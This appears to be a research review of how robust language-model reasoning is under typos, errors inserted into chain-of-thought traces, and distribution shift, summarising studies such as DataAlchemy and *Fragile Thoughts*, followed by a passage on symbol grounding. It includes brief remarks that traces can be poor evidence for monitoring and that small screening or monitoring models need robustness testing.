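Few users write in vertical snakes, but many make typing errors. Romanou and colleagues applied more ordinary changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of changes, the table gives the drop in percentage points caused by the most harmful change in the group:

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
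|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damage to individual words hurt every model's performance by a similar amount, including the strongest model's. But the damage was heavy. The standard typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of containing a typo, which is far worse than most people's typing. The GPT-5 figures also come from its minimal reasoning mode, so they are weak evidence of how the model performs when it reasons at length.

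The changes did the most harm when models had to write code. With misspelt or broken words in the prompt, Qwen3-32B's score on a programming benchmark fell from 37% to 1%. The models copied the damage into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", and the programs would not run. The intended logic was often still sound, but a test that marks only the final result gives these programs the same score as programs with faulty logic.

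Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive by running Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a chain of thought. They used three of the most harmful changes: typos, stray spaces and the deletion of small words such as "the".

| | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.0% | 89.2% | 2.8 points |
| With chain of thought | 93.0% | 90.6% | 2.4 points |

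Reasoning made the model more accurate on both sets of questions, but it reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the changes by only 0.4 points, or about 15%. (The paper's figure of 17% comes from dividing by the smaller drop.) Even this may overstate the benefit. The changes raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without a chain of thought, and from 7.0% to 9.4% with one. Both are increases of about a third, so on this measure reasoning made the model hardly less sensitive to changes in the text.

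To study when reasoning helps, Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the quality of each reasoning trace out of 100. Grades were 2 to 3 points lower on the changed questions, and traces that led to correct answers tended to have higher grades. They conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the change leaves the reasoning intact.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the grader had the correct answer to each question. The researchers removed the model's final answer from the trace and told the grader to ignore whether the model had got the answer right, but a grader with the solution can usually detect whether an argument is heading towards it. This may explain some of the link between grades and correctness.

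### Which early failures remain

The newest models in these studies date from early 2026. The studies don't include GPT-6 Astra or any other model released since the middle of the year, so the most capable current systems may do better than these results suggest.

New names and numbers no longer cause much trouble for leading models on school-level problems. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points on that test in 2024. Irrelevant details have also become a minor problem, if they really are irrelevant. The 2026 replication, which also covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, supports this, but it was small and, unlike CatAttack, did not include sentences selected because they mislead models.

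Models' trouble with the riddle about Alice's brother lasted longer. A revised version of *Alice in Wonderland* covers early reasoning models and shows that DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini still did well on some variants of its problems and badly on others. Long chains of thought had therefore not removed this uneven performance by early 2025. Whether it persists in current models is an open question, but it is easy to test by asking a few short questions many times.

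Badly damaged text still lowers even strong models' scores by several points, and unusual layouts can lower them further. The small open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 remain much more fragile than the leading commercial ones. Developers often choose small models to screen requests or monitor a larger system because they are cheap to run on every message. They should test these models on misspelt, padded and oddly formatted text rather than assume that the results for GPT-5.4 carry over.

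## Inserting errors into a model's reasoning

Changing the question tests both how well a model reads and how well it reasons. To test the reasoning more directly, researchers leave the question unchanged and edit the reasoning trace. They let a model solve a problem, cut its trace partway through, change a step and have the model continue from there. Something similar happens in ordinary use when a model gets a faulty search result mid-task or takes over another model's unfinished work.

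One GSM8K question is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. A correct trace works out 3 + 4 = 7, then 16 − 7 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. Suppose a tester stops the model after the first sum and changes it to 3 + 4 = 6. There are three main ways the model can go on:

| What the model does | How it continues | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18 | $18 |
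| Corrects the error | "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7." 16 − 7 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18 | $18 |
| Carries the error forward | 16 − 6 = 10, and 10 × 2 = 20 | $20 |

A test that marks only the answer can't tell ignoring from correcting.

### An early version of the test

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's written steps affected its answer by inserting mistakes into them. A language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the 175-billion-parameter model being tested then generated the rest again from that point. One question asked what percentage of a fictional people own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this wasn't one of the options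 and chose 4.67%.

Inserting a mistake changed the answer about 52% of the time on algebra word problems, averaged over different positions for the mistake, but only 7% of the time on easy science questions. The model scored 96% on the science questions with or without a chain of thought, while on the algebra problems a chain of thought raised its score from 28% to 43%. But how much a chain of thought improves accuracy is only loosely related to how often a mistake in it changes the answer. On a set of logic questions, the answer changed 31% of the time, although a chain of thought had raised accuracy by only one point.

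Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain of thought changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the largest model's. These models predate reasoning models, and their traces averaged four sentences.

### Reasoning models usually recover

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a much larger test on nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They made seven kinds of change:

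| Group | Changes to the trace |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Another model adds a correct step; another model rewrites the whole trace so far in different words |
| Noise | Random characters scattered through a step; a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | A wrong step; an invented mathematical "fact"; the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic |

They kept only problems that all nine models had solved: 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled eight continuations after every change. A model passed if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. The whole experiment took about 2.9 million continuations.

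Most models still solved nearly all the problems, whatever change was made to their reasoning. Early changes reduced accuracy more than late ones, and the smallest model did worst. On the logic problems, it got 63% of answers right after one wrong step and 46% after five, though some of those failures may be due to ordinary randomness. QwQ-32B, one of the largest models, fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

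The researchers also had models continue one another's altered traces. QwQ-32B had a pass rate of at least 97% whichever model had started the trace, while the smallest model's was 65% to 68%. Recovery therefore depended mostly on which model continued the trace, and hardly at all on which had started it.

After their reasoning was changed, models often expressed doubt with phrases like "Wait, no". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after noise or misleading text was inserted, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. Their paraphrasing results fit this conclusion. Paraphrasing a trace reduced the share of doubtful sentences to about 8% and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. It also shortened the traces of seven of the nine models by 22%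 to 62%.

The paraphrasing result has other possible explanations. A paraphrase replaces everything the model has written so far, whereas the other changes affect a single step. GPT-5.1 compared samples of the paraphrases with the originals, and judged 7% in maths and 8% in logic not to be equivalent. On the logic problems, the researchers also tried adding the word "Wait" after each change. This raised the pass rate by up to 21 percentage points after the opening of an unrelated trace, but by no more than 3 after a paraphrase and less than 1 after a wrong step. Most models had little room to improve, but the evidence that prompting doubt helps is much stronger for unrelated text than for wrong steps.

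Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy. Their four-sentence traces probably contained few expressions of doubt for a paraphrase to remove.

Recovering from an insertion can make a model's reasoning much longer. A paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened traces by an average of 218% to 239%, depending on where it appeared. Two models account for much of this increase, each writing more than seven times as much as before, while the median model wrote about two and a half times as much. One of the two, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also wrote five times as much after a correct step was inserted, so the interruption itself seems to be the problem for that model.

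### Small models often carry errors forward

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of change. Wrong arithmetic lowered accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points and a change of units by 9. The drop was 3 points when the text attributed a false equation to the problem's author, 2 when steps were missing and 0.4 when there were irrelevant extra steps. The averages hide large differences between models:

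| Model | Correct solution so far | Wrong arithmetic | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% | 58 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% | 56 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% | 35 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% | 25 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% | None |

GPT-5.2's loss is small but probably real. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.04 regardless of which questions flipped. The paper's significance marks are unreliable, because they appear on a 7-point drop for one model but not on Llama's 35-point drop.

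Changing the units isn't necessarily an error. In one problem, the altered solution gives a jogging time as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes, which is the same length of time. That problem asks for hours, but others ask only "how long", so Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution.

*Fragile Thoughts* makes models sound much more brittle than von Recum and colleagues do, mainly because the two studies tested different models in different situations. The worst results in *Fragile Thoughts* come from small models not trained to reason at length. Those models were also finishing short solutions they hadn't written, with perhaps one or two steps left in which to notice a mistake. Asking a model to complete a solution may also suggest that the existing part is correct. Von Recum and colleagues tested reasoning models on their own long traces, used only problems those models had already solved,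 and allowed three wrong answers in eight. Where the studies overlap, they roughly agree that the strongest models lose little accuracy and the smallest often fail after a single wrong step.

### Harder tasks give the trace more influence

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined how the difficulty of a task affects the outcome. They altered one step in traces that had led to correct answers, and another model sorted the continuations into three groups. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B, on GSM8K, on a set of exam questions called MMLU and on a collection of harder reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard:

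| Tasks | Usual accuracy | Ignored | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the tasks were for the model, the more often an inserted error led to a wrong answer. The same was true within MMLU, where every question has the same format. The rate there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. As in the larger study of reasoning models, early errors did more harm, leading to wrong answers 33.5% of the time when inserted a quarter of the way through and 22.5% when inserted three-quarters of the way through.

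The split between "ignored" and "corrected" is much less reliable. In one trace, the inserted step claimed that "not True" equals True, and the model then used the right value without comment. It may have rejected the claim or never taken it into account. When Jia and Mu varied the instructions to the model that sorted the continuations, the share of correct-answer continuations it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators almost always agreed, and they classed many of the supposed corrections as ignored errors.

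The annotators also found that the automatic labels overstated how often errors carried forward on the hardest tasks, partly because some correct answers were scored as wrong. In a random sample, they put the rate at 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K. This is the same trend as in the table, but less steep.

In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for under 1%, but the kind of error can matter more than these figures suggest. On multi-step arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while inserting a misleading argument did so 18.6% of the time. An error seems to do the most damage when the task is hard for the model and the error affects something the model needs for its answer.

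A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs) carried errors forward less often, 16.8% of the time on the hardest tasks. But Jia and Mu altered only the solution the model wrote after its reasoning trace. If the intact trace was still in the model's input, the model could have copied the right answer from it.

### Inserted errors are easier than a model's own

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an outcome that the three categories don't cover. Given the question about Janet's eggs, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the false sum through its trace and concluded that Janet makes $20. It then reworked the problem in its final answer and wrote $18. Across GSM8K, the three distilled models in the study did this in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error within the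 trace in less than 6%.

Phan and colleagues attribute this recovery to a hidden ability to detect errors. They removed the question to check whether the models were ignoring the trace and solving the question again. The distilled models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. The altered trace usually still contained the numbers they needed, such as three eggs for breakfast and four for baking, so they could redo the sum. This is evidence that the models used the trace, but they also wrote out working in their final answers, which gave them a second chance to reason and may be enough to explain the recovery.

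Models recovered far less often from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report that a wrong trace led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of all questions, but most of those questions had correct traces. Among the wrong traces alone, the rate was at most about 11%, still far below the rate for inserted errors. The choice of problems probably explains much of the gap, because testers insert errors into problems that a model can usually solve, while its own errors are concentrated in problems it finds hard. High recovery rates from inserted errors are therefore weak evidence of how often a model will catch its own mistakes.

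A model's own mistakes can also be hard to see in its text. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that errors often appeared early and spread through steps that each made sense locally. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models rate their confidence out of 5, and the average was 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity instead of their words ranked a correct trace above a wrong one about 95% of the time. But the researchers could not use this signal to correct the errors. (Developers can also train models to recover from flawed reasoning, which a later section covers.)

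### How earlier text disturbs later reasoning

Earlier text can make a model less accurate even when nobody has tampered with it. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated competition problems in one prompt, asked for solutions in order and scored only the last one. All five open-weight models did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. The commercial models were less affected, though the team tested them only on single problems and sequences of four.

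To look for a cause, the researchers measured attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. For each new token, a unit called an attention head gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If $A_{t,j}$ is the weight on token $j$ when the model processes token $t$, the attention on a region of text $R$ is

$$\mu_R(t) = \sum_{j \in R} A_{t,j}$$

Golikov and colleagues averaged attention over all the heads in a layer and all the tokens of the fourth problem and its solution. In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of attention went to the three earlier problems and their solutions, which were irrelevant. They call this attention dilution and argue that models need a way to clear their working memory between steps.

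The measurements don't establish that attention to the earlier problems caused the lower scores. They cover only selected problems from the 2025 AIME and open-weight models small enough for the team's hardware. An average over heads can hide a few that behave very differently, and a large attention weight doesn't always mean a large effect on the output. If the four problems and solutions are about equally long, the first three make up at least three-quarters of that text while the model writes the fourth, so their share of the attention was much smaller than their length would suggest. A stronger test would block attention to the earlier problems and check whether accuracy recovers.

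Past mistakes seem to do additional harm. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors on a long, simple task when their earlier errors are still in the text they read. Asking a model to check itself did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns helped, but this only works when the model doesn't need the earlier ones. According to a summary of this work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models have the same problem, but it disappears when models reason before they answer.

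### What an ignored error means

If a model gives the right answer despite an inserted error, it may have reasoned robustly, or it may not have needed the trace. A tester can distinguish the two by asking the same questions without allowing any written steps, including in the final answer, where the distilled DeepSeek models redid their sums. Suppose a model scores 95% after an inserted error. If it also scores 95% without steps, the tester learns little about its reasoning, and the trace may be poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor the model by reading its trace. If it scores only 40% without steps, it needed the written reasoning and usually coped with the error.

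The comparison has to use tasks about as hard as those the model will face in practice, since a model can ignore its trace on easy questions and depend on it for hard ones. Inserting a correct step at the same point in a second set of traces also helps, because some models react to any interruption.

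## Testing on problems unlike the training data

The tests described so far change what a trained model reads. They can expose a failure, but they seldom show what the model learned, because the developers of large models rarely publish their training data. A model may solve a problem that looks new because it saw a near copy in training, and it may fail either because it reasoned badly or because it never came across something the problem requires.

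To separate these possibilities, a tester has to control the training data. The cleanest way is to train a model from scratch on artificial problems, leave out certain kinds, and then test the model on those. This gives the tester exact control over distribution shift, the difference between a model's training data and the cases it is tested on. Nobody can afford to retrain a leading model dozens of times with different parts of its data removed, so these experiments are less realistic and mostly use small models and problems that no user would ask about.

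### Two operations on strings of letters

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025). They argue that a chain of thought works on questions that resemble the training data but is a "brittle mirage" beyond them. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, applies two operations to strings of letters. F1 shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end.

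Each question gives a string and two operations to carry out in order. The model writes the string it gets after the first operation, which is its chain of thought, and then the final answer. For APPLE, the two possible orders go like this:

| Order | After the first operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| F1, then F2 | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| F2, then F1 | PPLEA | CCYRN |

The answers match because F1 changes the letters and F2 changes only their positions.

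Researchers trained models on some pairs of operations and tested them on others. They counted an output as an exact match only if both the step and the answer were right.

| Test | Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair | F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100% |
| New pair of known operations | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% |
| One unknown operation | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% |
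| Only unknown operations | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% |

The two zeros were inevitable because "F2" is an arbitrary label, and neither a model nor a person could know what it means without having seen it used. The second row is the important one because the model had seen F2 as a first step and as a second step, but never twice in a row.

Even the 0.01% score is luck. A few strings, such as ANAN, give the same result under both operations, so a model that applies the wrong one still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (0.006%) have this property, but that is enough to account for the whole score.

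Models also sometimes got the intermediate step right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. When they had to apply F2 twice, the intermediate string was always right but the answer almost never was. Models that had learned only F1 then F2, when tested on F2 then F1, got every answer right and every intermediate string wrong. They had applied the operations in the order they knew, which gives the same final result for these two operations. A test that checked only answers would have missed this error.

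In one example, a model trained only to apply F1 and then F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet and applying it twice restores the original.

Zhao and colleagues then added an operation that reverses the string, so the order of operations would matter. Models trained on F2 followed by a reversal got nothing right on a reversal followed by F2, which confirms that the earlier perfect answers came from a coincidence of the arithmetic.

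Further training repaired the failures quickly. It was generally enough for 15 in every 100,000 examples to show the missing pair. This fast recovery isn't good evidence that the models already had the parts and only needed a hint about combining them, because the method also worked on models that had never seen F2. The researchers call such training a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases but leaves the next unfamiliar case as hard as before.

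A weakness in the design limits how far the result extends. In each of these tests, the training data contained many strings but at most three pairs of operations. The models could get everything right in training by memorising each pair as a fixed procedure, so they did not need to learn F1 and F2 as separate parts.

### Longer strings, extra steps and noise

Models trained on strings of four letters scored zero on strings of three or five. They tended to produce four-letter outputs anyway. Given IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. The problem shrank when the researchers regrouped the training text into varying lengths, but not when they padded every example to the same length.

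Changing the number of steps had the same effect. A model trained to apply F1 twice was asked to apply it once to AABD, which gives NNOQ. It wrote some stray letters and NNOQ, then applied F1 again and answered AABD. Mixing one-step and two-step problems in training improved results on both kinds, but increasing the share of one kind worsened results on the other.

For the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they added more noise, and changes to the letters or operations lowered it more than changes to the rest of the prompt. Some of these tests are unfair by the standards set out earlier in this report, because replacing a letter with a noise symbol makes the original answer impossible to recover, and deleting an operation changes the question. But inserting a symbol leaves all the information in place, and insertion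 lowered accuracy the most, which is good evidence of brittleness.

### What the risk bound shows

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

- $R_{\text{test}}$ is the model's expected loss (a score for how wrong it is) on the test questions.
- $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is its average loss on the $n$ training examples.
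- $B$ is the largest possible loss.
- $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, so it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
- The last term allows for an unlucky training sample, and it shrinks as $n$ grows.

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $B = 1$. With 10,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.012. If there are no training errors and $\Delta$ is 0.1, the test error is at most about 21% by the theorem.

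The theorem gives only an upper bound on error, which even a model that answered every question correctly would satisfy. For a pair of operations that never appears in training, the two distributions don't overlap, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the bound is at least 200%. Error can't exceed 100%, so the theorem allows any error rate in the case that matters most. It also has no term for the chain of thought and would apply equally to a model that answered without one.

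The proof also has a gap. It gets the last term from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. This works if the model is fixed before the sample is drawn, but here the model is trained on the same sample used to measure its loss.

Suppose, for example, that a lookup table memorises 10,000 random four-letter questions and fails on all others. Its training error is zero, and if the test questions come from the same distribution, $\Delta$ is zero too. The theorem then gives an error bound of 1.2%, with 95% confidence, but the table contains only about 2% of the possible strings, so it gets about 98% of new questions wrong.

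One standard way to repair the bound is to measure the loss on examples that weren't used in training. Another is to choose the model from a fixed list of $M$ candidates and replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$, though for a large network $M$ is so large that the bound usually becomes useless. The paper's experiments don't depend on the bound, and they are the main evidence for its thesis.

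### Whether the results carry over to large models

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that the paper draws broad conclusions from a model with about 600,000 parameters, which he considers far too small to reason. He also argues that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because there is only one thing to do at each step. Real reasoning models choose between approaches and turn back when one fails, and the DataAlchemy traces don't allow either. Finally, he complains that the paper never compares models with people, who also do badly outside their own fields.

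The comparison with people is a fair objection to the word "mirage", but it doesn't help anyone predict when a model will fail. Besides, most people who had learned both operations could surely do F2 twice. The objection about turning back is stronger, because the reasoning models in the previous section often recovered from errors after expressing doubt.

On size, the current version of the paper has a partial reply. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and saw the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B:

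| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair, two steps | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of known operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One step | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.3% |
| Familiar pair, 5% noise | 32% | 10% |

So size alone doesn't solve the problem. But the fine-tuning was long and narrow, with 24,000 updates on batches of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples of a single artificial task. After training on that many two-step puzzles, a model may well use two steps for everything. The table is better evidence of how narrow imitation training affects a large model than of what the model could do before it. A fairer test would describe the operations in plain English to the original model and let it reason at length.

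Large models also learn from far more varied text, in which the same operation appears in many combinations. This favours learning each operation separately, but whether they do so depends a good deal on how developers train them afterwards.

### Training on combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar string task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and got nearly the opposite result. Their model first learned individual string functions. After reinforcement learning on simple combinations, it could solve combinations it had never seen, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Imitation training on the same data produced none of this. In their summary of the work, the researchers add that reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine them.

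Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, put numbers on the difference. They used 24 string functions, gave the model solutions to imitate for chains of three, and tested it on unseen chains of four:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on chains of three | 42.6% |

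In a separate experiment with a large and varied set of combinations, a model trained only by imitation got 30% of unseen pairs right. That is far above the 0.01% in the other study, which fits the suspicion that three pairs of operations were too few, although the two studies also differ in other ways. After reinforcement learning, the model still did worse on unfamiliar combinations, getting 98% of familiar chains of three right and 55% of unfamiliar ones.

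The same pattern appears outside string puzzles. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to insert and delete items in lists, trees and other data structures. Training on single operations barely improved performance on sequences of operations, while training on sequences improved both. They trained on problems of size 5 to 10 and tested up to size 30. Imitation training worked well at the sizes seen in training, but performance collapsed on larger problems. Reinforcement learning held up better, though it also broke down fairly quickly on tasks that require merging results from separate branches.

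*OMEGA* (2025) agrees with the other studies, because its training deliberately left out every problem that combined the two mathematical skills being tested. Models that had mastered both skills through reinforcement learning mostly failed on problems that needed them together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is an exception. Its model trained only on single skills, yet solved 60–70% of problems in some unseen combinations. This may be because the model wrote programs, whose parts are designed to fit together. It struggled when a problem called for a different kind of solution.

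The conflict over whether reinforcement learning alone can teach a model to solve combined problems is harder to resolve. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning brought no gain unless the model had already imitated solutions to some combined problems. The combined problems used for reinforcement learning had three to five parts, and the model would learn nothing from them if they were so hard that every attempt failed.

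Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, support this explanation. They trained small models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models could solve, also improved results on problems with 15 to 20. The models' skills transferred to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, only if the original training had included a little of that setting (1% was enough, but 0.1% was not).

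These gains can go beyond what the original model was likely to find by chance. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) gave a model puzzles that were too long to solve one rule at a time within its token limit. The model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test puzzles. After reinforcement learning, it could solve puzzles of this difficulty within 16 attempts by merging several rules into one valid step. A version trained to imitate its own successful attempts also invented shortcuts, but most were invalid.

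Together, these studies weaken the data-distribution view but don't refute it. A model's training data still largely determines where it fails. But a problem isn't "unlike the training data" just because it involves a combination the model has never seen, since models with suitable training solve many such problems.

### When a new question has familiar steps

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, offer a more useful way to think about novelty. Suppose a model has learned to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add, but has never seen a problem like 7 × 26. It can still solve this new problem using only familiar steps: 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

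The error of a chain of thought can be split into two parts. The first is the error the model would make on the last step if everything before it were right. This is small if the last step resembles the training data, however strange the original question. The second comes from earlier mistakes, which lead the model to a different last step. This part can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how sensitive each step is to errors in the one before.

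By this account, doing F2 twice should have been easy because each step was familiar, but the models failed because they had learned each pair as a unit. A tester should check whether the individual steps, as well as the question, are new to the model.

### Unlikely text and planning problems

The idea that training data shapes a model's failures is older than reasoning models. McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text. One of their tests used the same 13-place cipher as F1, in which "Fgnl urer!" decodes to "Stay here!". The method is identical for a common phrase and for gibberish, so any difference in accuracy reflects the text. A follow-up, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), sorted words into five groups by probability and encoded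 them with all 25 possible shifts. Its title lists probability, memorisation and noisy reasoning as influences on the result.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati reported in 2024 that models with chain-of-thought prompts also failed to generalise in planning tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite this as evidence that models lack true algorithmic reasoning.

Newer models do much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight areas, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks. An independent program checked every plan. They also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes the text very unlikely but leaves the logic unchanged. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

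| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Unlikely text still hurts performance somewhat, but the loss has shrunk to about 6% for the strongest model. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used many more tokens on the scrambled tasks.

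The researchers had no control over the training data, so familiarity could still explain part of this. Even with random names, Gemini recognised four of the eight areas from their structure, including the block-stacking one. However, it solved seven fewer tasks in the four areas it recognised and seven fewer in the other four, so recognising an area doesn't seem to have limited the drop.

### Using the idea on a real system

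Distribution shift is a useful explanation of brittleness only if researchers can measure the shift before seeing the results. Otherwise they can account for any result by deciding afterwards whether the question was familiar to the model. Zhao and colleagues concede that the shift is very difficult to measure for commercial models because the training data is secret. Without that measurement, other explanations, such as missing grounding, remain possible.

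A company that fine-tunes its own model controls that part of the training, so it can copy the F2 test. For example, a company training a small model to screen harmful requests on several topics in several languages can leave out one topic in one language, while keeping that topic in the other languages and that language for the other topics. If the model catches 95% of harmful requests in the familiar pairings and 60% in the missing one, it has partly learned the pairings as units. Repeating the test with a different pairing left out each time shows whether the gap is general. If it is, the remedy would be to train on more varied combinations, since adding examples of one missing pairing would mostly fix only that pairing.

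## Deciding whether missing grounding is the cause

Narrow training data could account for many of the failures described so far, but Kempt and Lavie argue that reasoning models are brittle because nothing connects their words to the world. If they are right, more varied training text would only postpone the failures, and a model would need senses, a body or some outside check before anyone could rely on its reasoning. The idea is older than language models, and its early versions were about meaning, not reliability.

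### Symbols defined only by other symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols inside a machine could have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them when they read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to.

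Harnad was writing about the AI of his day, programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he thought the grounding problem was solvable and suggested combining such programs with neural networks. His paper therefore doesn't show that a neural network can't have meaning. Later writers widened the claim, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies it to any system whose internal representations have only statistical links to each other and none to things outside the system.

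Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the case against language models specifically. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of things people use them to communicate. Each member of $M$ pairs an expression $e$ with an intent $i$. A model trained only to predict text sees a great many $e$'s and no $i$'s, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of such data is enough to recover the pairs.

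Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one islander's replies so well that it can take her place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat praise that fitted similar messages. When a bear attacks that same islander and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

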